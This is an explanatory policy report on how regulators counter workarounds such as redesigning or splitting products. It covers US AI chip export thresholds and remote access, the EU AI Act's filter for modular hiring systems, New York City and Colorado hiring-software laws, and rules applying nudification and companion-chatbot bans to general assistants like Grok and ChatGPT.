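BIS uses numerical thresholds for AI processors. Its first set, from October 2022, covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, with the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second, and later took the same approach with the H800. Both new chips fell outside the definition but were still very useful for AI.

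BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023. SIA (2024), the American semiconductor industry's association, describes that rule as a refinement meant to serve the national security aims of the 2022 controls more effectively. The revised test ignores link speed, so redesigns like the A800 no longer help. It uses two measures:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip is rated at several lengths, the highest result counts.
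- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the silicon made with advanced transistors.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

A data centre chip falls into the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second category, for somewhat weaker chips, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The figures below use Nvidia's published peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, not the higher speeds it advertises for data containing many zeros.

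| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Stricter category, on TPP alone |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Stricter category, on TPP alone |
| L4 | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Stricter category, because of density |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both categories |

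The L4 shows why BIS added a density measure. Its TPP is well under half the A100's, so a limit on TPP alone would have let a buyer replace each A100 with three L4s. Dividing a chip does not change its density. If Nvidia cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density of 6.0, and the stricter category would still cover all three. Four equal chips would escape, because each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600. Drafters need some such floor to exempt harmless small chips, and they have to rely on the cost and lost speed of joining many small chips to discourage anyone from going below it.

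A manufacturer can also lower density by spreading the same performance over more silicon. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, is as large as the H200 but has much of its processing capacity disabled. Its TPP is 32 points below the nearest threshold. Manufacturers can't do this often because wasting silicon is expensive, but Nvidia evidently thought the Chinese market was worth the expense. The H20 also kept very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model but wasn't measured by the thresholds. The US government later blocked the H20 and then let sales resume.

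BIS found a similar flaw in its definition of advanced memory chips, which relied on the spacing of their circuits. Manufacturers could fit much more memory into the same area without reducing the spacing, by making the cells more compact or stacking them. In December 2024 BIS replaced that criterion with measures of cell size and memory density, partly to prevent "possible future workarounds". These measures come closer to capturing the improvement in a chip, since reducing the spacing is only one way to achieve it.

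A threshold also depends on someone reporting the figures honestly. A factory that makes a chip for an outside designer may not know how the designer will package or sell it. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei obtained processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by ordering them through another company. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a BIS rule, reversed the burden of proof. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS now presumes that processors made with advanced techniques belong in the stricter category and are meant for data centres, unless the factory or packager overcomes the presumption in one of three ways. In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for chips from designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

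### Selling the H200 and renting it out

The H200 far exceeds the 2023 thresholds, so exporting it to China requires a licence. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The policy therefore now includes a limit on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had preserved in the H20.

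The conditions also address redesigns by requiring that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out and that the exporter explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. A company may export to China and Macau at most half as many units of the product as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

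By late 2026 the policy mattered less than its wording suggests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that on 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, where the authorities had already been refusing most deliveries. The summary of BIS's November rule does not list the January policy among its changes, so another manufacturer with a similar chip could presumably still apply.

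A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country, which is a clear case of substitution. BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive its code.

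BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that position. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another listed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that starts to serve such customers later also needs a licence. The chips themselves now require a licence for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

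Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Suppose an operator provides Chinese customers with 400 H200s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if a network lets the sites share resources, balance work and copy data as one system, BIS counts them as "linked data centers" and combines their TPP, which brings the total to 12.7 million. The law firm also reports that exporters cannot avoid this control by building the chips into a foreign product and relying on the *de minimis* rule.

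Counting linked sites together stops one operator from dividing a large data centre on paper. It does not obviously help when one customer rents modest amounts from several unconnected operators, since none of them can see what the others provide. Covering that case would require operators to report large customers to an authority that could add up each customer's use.

The November rule also contains a function-specific exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. These need no licence because BIS does not consider them the same threat. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customers run, which is harder to check than how many chips it owns.

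### What carries over to software

Some of these methods do not require a physical object. A regulator can assess a software component, such as the face-matching module in the store management suite, as if it were sold alone, as BIS does with the browser in the exercise bike. A rule can also cover a ready-made slot for a regulated function. It can treat parts that share data and work as one system, as BIS does with linked data centres, unless the supplier shows that they are separate.

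Percentage thresholds work less well for AI software than for machines, whose parts have market prices. The face-matching module may have no market price, so the seller of the suite can assign it whatever share of the total price produces the result the seller wants. Counting lines of code is no better, since a few lines may be enough to call a powerful model that runs elsewhere.

The stack count works only because a memory stack can't be in two places at once. Someone who copies a model file still has the original, so comparing the number of files sent with the number returned would be useless. In January 2025, the United States added the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to its export list through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

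Computing power can still be counted because it comes from physical chips, and thresholds for training frontier models rely on this. But it is the wrong thing to measure for most function-specific rules, since a laptop can match faces or rank CVs. A drafter could instead count uses, such as the number of people a system compares or assesses. A provider that runs the system on its own servers can record that number, and an inspector can check the records. The provider cannot record uses by customers who run their own copies.

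Laboratory testing also works differently for software. A laboratory can test a sample of H200s and infer the speed of the rest of the batch, because the chips are alike and stay alike. Copies of a program may also be identical when tested, but the provider can change all of them overnight, as BriefCam did.

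## Judging a decision system that is split into modules

A software vendor can try to avoid rules on systems that make decisions about people by splitting the system into modules, much as an exporter might ship a controlled machine as parts. One module reads the application, another looks up facts and another sorts the results, and the vendor can truthfully describe each as clerical work. The AI Act is open to this approach because it exempts software that does only minor tasks.

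### The filter in Article 6(3)

The exemption, known as the filter, is open only to systems for a listed use, not to safety components of regulated products. In the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must intend the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

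- **A narrow procedural task**, such as turning loose documents into structured data, sorting them into categories or spotting duplicates.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as polishing a text that someone has already drafted.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as a teacher's unusual grading. The system must not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
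- **Preparing for an assessment**, for example by indexing, searching or linking files.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to assess the risk separately. But the European Commission interprets all four narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for does a procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement and does not qualify. A tool can prepare for a decision on benefits by finding the relevant legal provisions, but not by recommending what to decide in a particular case.

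A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is minor. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because the software may not be judging or predicting anything. The rule is not limited to profiling job applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software during a recruitment round to spot departures from its usual hiring pattern. The software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and the filter does not apply.

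Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must document their reasons before sale, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's 2026 amendment kept the registration but shortened it. A provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to list the member states where it sells the system or summarise why the system is not high-risk. The amendment saves providers little work, because they have to write up their reasons anyway. An employer who looks up a CV tool in the database, as the Commission encourages customers to do, will now find the words "narrow procedural task" without an explanation.

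The filter encourages unbundling because it applies to each "AI system", and the provider has considerable control over where one system ends and the next begins. A vendor with a high-risk ranking product could divide it into several small tools and claim the filter for each. If every claim succeeded, the vendor and its customers would each avoid their high-risk duties.

### The rule on split architectures

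In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". If the combined system serves a listed use, it is high-risk, and a module that would have been exempt on its own loses its exemption. The Commission says it wants to stop providers from avoiding classification through system design. Paragraph 90, in the part on the filter, repeats the rule.

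Under paragraph 76, a strictly procedural or preparatory function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the examination of a case. A module with its own installer, manual and price can therefore still lose the exemption if its output goes into the decision. The American rule on linked data centres works similarly.

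### A hiring product with four modules

Elm, an invented vendor, sells employers a single product with four modules. A document reader turns CVs into database fields. A duplicate detector finds people who have applied twice. A scorer rates each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. A letter drafter writes the invitations and rejections. One of Elm's customers receives 2,000 applications, and its recruiter reads the 50 with the highest scores.

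| Module | Alone | In Elm's product | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Exempt | Part of the high-risk system | The scorer works from the fields it fills in |
| Duplicate detector | Exempt if it only marks duplicates | Part of the high-risk system if it removes applications before scoring | A false match could remove an applicant |
| Scorer | High-risk | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles applicants |
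| Letter drafter | Probably exempt | Probably still exempt | It runs after the recruiter's decision |

Most of these answers have close parallels in the draft. The European Commission exempts software that organises CV information into a searchable database for recruiters, and a tool that emails applicants a personalised acknowledgement. A tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview is high-risk.

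There is good reason to classify the reader differently when its output goes to a scorer, even though its code is the same in both columns, because the same fault then does more damage. Suppose the reader cannot handle two-column CVs and drops the right-hand column, where many people list their qualifications. A recruiter who reads every application will notice the gap and open the original file. If the scorer reads the applications instead, those people get low scores and the recruiter never sees their CVs.

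It is less certain whether the letter drafter qualifies for the filter. Read alone, paragraph 90 rules out the filter for any module that forms part of a system whose joint outputs influence a decision, and Elm sells the letter drafter as part of such a system. Paragraph 76 would exempt the letter drafter if Elm can separate it from the rest of the system. The final guidelines should make clear that paragraph 76 prevails. They should also correct a cross-reference in paragraph 90, which points to a paragraph about natural persons instead of the one on split systems.

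### Changing the design

If Elm removes the scorer and recruiters read all 2,000 applications, the remaining modules are exempt. Elm only has to document its reasoning and register the systems.

Elm could instead replace the scorer with three modules that report facts. One counts years of experience, one sorts degrees into standard categories, and one checks professional licences against official registers. The draft would exempt the degree sorter and the licence checker if Elm sold them alone, and probably the counter too. Elm would also supply a spreadsheet that awards points for each fact and ranks the applicants by total. The spreadsheet does ordinary arithmetic, so it may not count as AI. An inspector who examined each piece separately would find nothing high-risk, yet the recruiter would still read only the top 50 applications. Paragraph 75 matters most for a design like this, because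 the modules' combined outputs determine which applications the recruiter reads.

The answer changes again if Elm withdraws the spreadsheet and instead displays the facts beside each application, with applications listed in the order they arrived. Software that presents facts without weighing them may fall outside the recruitment entry. If an employer then built its own points formula, Elm could argue that ranking was never part of its product's purpose, and the argument would be stronger if its manuals had never suggested such a formula.

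Search functions are harder to classify. The draft exempts the searchable CV database, but it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk when recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the database for "forklift licence" and reads only the results has also made a shortlist. A workable rule could exempt a search that returns every exact match in order of arrival, and cover one that determines which applicants match the criteria most closely. The Commission's examples are consistent with this distinction but do not state it.

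Who chooses the criteria also matters. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt as a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it influences who can get the job, and the European Commission considers it high-risk.

Elm could even keep the scorer and sell it to someone else. A tool that compares a CV with a vacancy and suggests improvements is outside the recruitment entry if only the applicant sees the results. Elm could also run its statistical checks on anonymised records of completed hiring decisions to look for bias. The filter's condition on patterns covers that use, provided the checks do not influence applications still under review.

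A small change to the letter drafter would have the opposite effect. If it automatically sent a rejection to everyone who scored below 60, no recruiter would have made the decision to reject them.

### Harmless tools in a high-risk system

A document reader is among the most harmless kinds of office software, but joint assessment subjects Elm's to high-risk requirements because of the module next to it. According to an analysis in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), assessing systems jointly could materially change how the exemptions apply, though the draft does not rule out assessing components separately where they are genuinely separable.

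That is the draft's reply to the objection, and the law firm Freshfields calls it a "limited carve-out". It is narrow because most helper modules exist to feed something else, so the condition on structuring or feeding outputs excludes nearly everything that runs before the scorer. The carve-out mainly covers modules that run after the scorer or alongside it, such as the letter drafter or a tool that finds a free hour for an interview.

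The objection is weaker than it appears, at least when one vendor supplies every module. The reader module is high-risk in the hiring product because its mistakes there can keep someone from getting an interview. That does not make it high-risk if Elm also sells it to law firms for archiving old files, which is a separate product with a separate purpose.

The final guidelines could keep the requirements proportionate by treating Elm's reader as the FDA treats the questionnaire in the brain injury test. Elm would have to test whether misread CVs distort the scores, but would not have to prepare a full set of high-risk documents for the reader itself, which copies text into boxes.

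### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Elm's product stays in the high-risk category if Elm keeps the scorer and requires a recruiter to approve every shortlist, since the product's purpose is the same. Exempting products that add a reviewer would also be circular. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so an exempt product would no longer need a reviewer, and Elm could remove the one it had added.

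The reviewer's position in the process matters too. Elm's customer reads only 50 of 2,000 applications, so its recruiter can turn down a weak applicant whom the scorer overrated but cannot rescue a strong one among the 1,950 they never see. In one European Commission example, a matching tool is high-risk even though recruiters are free to override its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another, software checks applicants' backgrounds, and an employer may exclude those the software marks "high risk" before a caseworker opens their files.

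The filter is more likely to apply when the human work comes first. If a recruiter has read every application and made a choice, software that tidies the written reasons is improving a finished human activity. Software that flags a departure from past practice can prompt a second look, as long as it does not profile anyone and the reviewer reconsiders the whole case, not only the flag. But if the software proposes a substantially different shortlist, it is no longer improving the recruiter's work, and the filter does not apply.

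### New York City's Local Law 144

No provider has yet had to rely on the filter, so there is no direct evidence of how honestly or accurately providers will classify their own systems. The closest evidence comes from New York City, where employers have largely decided for themselves since July 2023 whether a law on hiring software covers them.

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law applies to software that serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's final rule, an employer meets that test if it does any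 of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement

The rule leaves out tools that only convert or transcribe text, so Elm's reader would be exempt. The scorer would be covered, at least as Elm's customer uses it, because the score alone determines which 50 people go forward. In the city's own example, an employer needs an audit even though it uses a tool only to screen CVs at an early stage, not to make the final hiring decision.

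The weighting test is easier to escape. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If it lowers the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, the law does not apply, although the software is the same. On a literal reading, an employer can also escape the test by dividing the score. It might give 30% to a skills score, 30% to an experience score and 40% to an interview. Neither score outweighs the interview, so neither meets the test, but together they supply 60% of the result. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring the weights of all automated outputs to be added together, which is roughly what paragraph 75 does for the AI Act.

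In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer whose report could not be found might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool does not meet the test. It might also have put the report on an obscure page, or never have heard of the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. They point out that two employers can use the same model but have different duties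 because they give its output different weight.

The published audits may show better results than the unpublished ones. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, the software selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. Employers with worse results had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them, or not to publish. The researchers suggest that employer discretion may explain the pattern, but they could not confirm this because they had no access to unpublished audits.

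Weak enforcement is another explanation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of their test calls went to the wrong place. The auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A company may account for more than one of these instances.

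The low number of published audits therefore has at least two plausible causes. The available figures are not enough to separate these causes, which may also reinforce each other. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that decides the law does not apply will do neither, which leaves inspectors without the evidence they would need to question that decision. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

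The AI Act handles part of this problem better. The provider must classify the product once for all customers, so an employer cannot change the classification by adjusting a percentage. A provider that claims the filter also leaves a record in the database that an inspector can start from, and one that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can be penalized. But a provider that decides its product is not for a listed use does not register it, so an outsider who searches for it will again find nothing. A drafter could ask every vendor that sells software to recruiters to declare in one line whether its product evaluates applicants, which would take honest vendors almost no effort.

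### Colorado's test

Colorado's test is broader than New York City's. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced its AI law, which regulated "high-risk" systems, with an act on automated decision-making technology. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027. A pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

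The act defines its scope in two steps. First, the technology must process personal data and produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This covers most of Elm's modules. Second, under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the duties apply only to technology used "to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a person's access to employment, housing, insurance or education.

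The table compares the three tests, using the Commission's draft for the AI Act.

| How an employer uses Elm's software | AI Act | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone picks the top 50 | High-risk | Law applies | Act applies |
| Score 30%, interview 35%, written test 35% | High-risk | Law does not apply | Act probably applies |
| Two scores at 30% each, interview 40% | High-risk | Law does not apply, read literally | Act probably applies |
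| The reader organises CVs and a recruiter reads them all | Exempt, but Elm must register it | Law does not apply | Act probably does not apply |

New York City's test assumes that employers decide by formula, though it looks the most precise. A recruiter who sees a score of 38 before opening a CV may read it less generously, even if the score has no official weight. "Materially influence" can cover that recruiter, but an inspector would struggle to prove the influence. The inspector could compare how often recruiters interview low-scoring candidates when they can and cannot see the scores.

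Colorado's test also has the same problem as New York City's, because it depends on what the employer does with the output. The act places duties on developers as well as employers, and a developer may not know how much weight its customers give a score. The AI Act avoids this by basing its test on what the provider intends, and the Commission's draft requires only that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision. A drafter who prefers a test based on use could include a presumption that any score or ranking of an individual materially influences the decision, and let the employer rebut it with records of how it made the decision.

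## Applying single-purpose rules to general-purpose chatbots

Elm sells its software to recruiters, so an inspector at least knows which function to look for. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Grok is a single product that may edit photographs, help with homework and keep lonely people company. Legislators first encountered some of these functions in dedicated apps that removed the clothes from people in photographs, played a romantic partner or offered counselling. General assistants can now do much the same, and lawmakers have had to decide whether rules prompted by those apps should also cover the assistants.

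### Sexual images without consent

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that within days users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls, including some that regulators said depicted minors. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. The function was bundled into an ordinary editing tool, so users did not need a separate nudification app.

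JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* reports that Ofcom, which enforces the UK's online safety rules, and the Information Commissioner's Office both announced investigations into X. Ofcom lacked the power to investigate xAI, which supplied the tool.

The UK and the EU have since adopted rules on such tools, but neither set can be used against xAI for what it did in January 2026, because the British offence took effect on 29 June and the European prohibition on 2 December. Grok is still a good test of their wording.

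The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. It is covered if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the supplier provided it for that use, so a prosecutor does not have to prove what the supplier intended. The maximum sentence is three years. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent.

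Summaries of the offence disagree about how far it extends. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes it as covering a tool or service that "can generate" the images. Under that capability test, the offence would cover almost any good image editor, and the supplier would have to rely on the defence. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes the target as software "designed to strip clothes" from pictures of real people, which would exclude Grok because xAI designed it for other things.

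The statutory wording does not require the prohibited use to be a product's sole or main one, so the seller of a nudification app does not escape the ban by adding a tool that removes red eyes. But a product's ability to nudify is not enough, since the supplier must provide it *for* that use. In their letter to Lord Davies, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) present the clause as a ban on "nudification tools", which suggests that they mainly had dedicated products in mind.

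On the day of Grok's update, a reasonable person would probably have said that xAI was supplying an image editor. A week later, the circumstances included thousands of sexual images and a public outcry. A prosecutor could argue that a company that keeps offering a tool it knows many people use to make such images is now supplying it partly for that purpose. A court might answer that knowing about misuse is different from supplying the tool for it. The offence also covers acts abroad only by UK nationals and UK bodies, so to convict an American company, a prosecutor would have to show that offering Grok to British users counts as supply in England and Wales.

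The EU's prohibition deals with general-purpose tools more directly. The European Commission did not propose a prohibition in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, and the final text describes the circumstances that trigger the prohibition in more detail than either version.

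The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* forbids providers from marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also forbids marketing a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if its design, training, capabilities or features make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct observed or reported misuse. The second ban depends on the system's capabilities and safeguards, regardless of how many other things the system does.

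| | UK offence | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Supply "for use as a generator", as a reasonable person would see it | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards |
| Role of safeguards | A defence that the supplier must prove | Part of the test for systems with another purpose |
| Role of consent | Relevant to the defence | Images made with explicit consent are outside |
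| An add-on file that makes an image model produce nudes | Covered if supplied for that use | Unclear, because the prohibition applies to AI systems |
| Grok in January 2026, had the rule applied | Arguable | Probably covered for images of intimate parts, unless xAI's safeguards were adequate |

Grok's users relied on a built-in feature and modified nothing, and the number of images shows that the result was reproducible. A European case would therefore depend on what xAI had done to prevent such images. The recitals list possible measures, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They also state that a provider with continuing control over its system, for instance through a web interface, may need to follow up reports of misuse.

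Even so, the prohibition might not cover everything that happened on X. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude realistic pictures of partial nudity. A user who put a real colleague in a bikini without her consent would not have made a prohibited image. The AI Forensics estimate is of "sexual images", a broader category, so it doesn't show how many of the 6,700 would be prohibited.

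The required standard of safety is also unsettled. Euronews (2026) reported that, under the provisional agreement, developers of large models would be directly responsible if people used their systems to create such images. The adopted text is milder, because a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the rule when somebody gets past them. But its article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while its recitals accept state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If users made 100,000 attempts and a filter stopped 99% of them, 1,000 images would still get through. The recitals might accept that filter, but a woman shown in one of those images probably would not consider it reliable.

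Models that anyone can download raise the problem of unbundling. One developer may publish an image model, a second may publish a small add-on file trained on nude photographs, and a third may build the app in which a user combines them. The British offence can cover the add-on by itself because it includes things that help create the images. The European prohibition applies most clearly to the finished app.

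AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for misuse by others. The final text partly addresses that concern by excluding results that require significant technical modification and by considering a system's release strategy. Loading an add-on takes little effort but changes the output a great deal, so the European Commission should clarify whether "significant" refers to effort or effect.

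The EU prohibition on use applies only to deployers, which excludes someone who uses Grok privately at home. British criminal law, however, already covers people who create or request such images of an adult. The Crime and Policing Act is also set to bring AI chatbots under the UK's rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). This may matter more for a general assistant than the nudification offence does, because a regulator would not first have to decide what the assistant is for.

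### Companionship

New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). California followed in October with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) compares SB 243's definition with those that Washington and Oregon adopted in March 2026, which apply from January 2027.

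California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions count towards that capability. ZwillGen points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its maker intends, and concludes that it covers many general-purpose language models.

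The exemptions support that conclusion. SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT helps with productivity, but also with other things. The exemption for video games is stricter. A game character qualifies only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else. A studio therefore loses the exemption if it uses an unrestricted language model to generate a character's dialogue. An inspector can test this by talking to the character, which is easier than establishing what a bot is "used only for".

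California Assembly committees have described companion chatbots inconsistently. The Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes them as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated relationships. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because many of them use emotional language, remember earlier chats and flatter their users. The privacy committee's description is closer to the statute, which does not mention marketing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* still predicts uncertainty about general-purpose products, partly because it is unclear when repeated conversations amount to a sustained relationship.

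Washington's definition is similar but omits the reference to social needs. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), by the law firm Hunton, lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions, which would suggest that ChatGPT is exempt. The wording that Gluck reproduces is much narrower. It exempts only a stand-alone device with a speaker and voice commands, and only if the device does not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. It does not exempt an assistant on a phone or website.

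Oregon's law covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained, human-like relationship or companionship. To be covered, a system must do this by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A general assistant that remembers the user and keeps up a personal conversation, but waits for the user to raise anything emotional, is not covered.

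| Product | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold as a virtual friend | Covered | Covered | Covered if it does all three things |
| General assistant that remembers its users | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Shop's customer service bot | Exempt if used only for that | Exempt unless it sustains a relationship and stirs emotions | Exempt if it operates solely for that |
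| Game character that talks only about the game | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Oregon's approach excludes the homework helper, but it also lets a companion app fall outside the category by dropping one behavior. If the app stopped asking how the user's evening had been, but still answered warmly when the user brought it up, its maker could argue that the law no longer applied. The change would do some good, since an unprompted question can draw a lonely user back into conversation, but the user might remain attached to the app.

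The broader definitions have the opposite problem. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a chatbot used to build brand loyalty may fall into Washington's "companion" category. If a shoe shop's bot remembers that a customer is training for a marathon, asks how it is going and consoles them after an injury, it has most of the features that worried the legislature, even though the shop installed it to sell shoes. Washington's exemption for customer service then no longer applies, for good reason.

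In September 2026 California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which protects children who use companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it raises the same question of whether general-purpose assistants are covered, but the duties are much heavier. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. They include risk assessments and default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

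*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) discusses how the bill would affect ChatGPT's memory, which makes sense only if OpenAI expects the law to cover ChatGPT. That expectation does not bind a court. SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the first real test of the definition may come from a private lawsuit rather than a regulator.

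### Therapy

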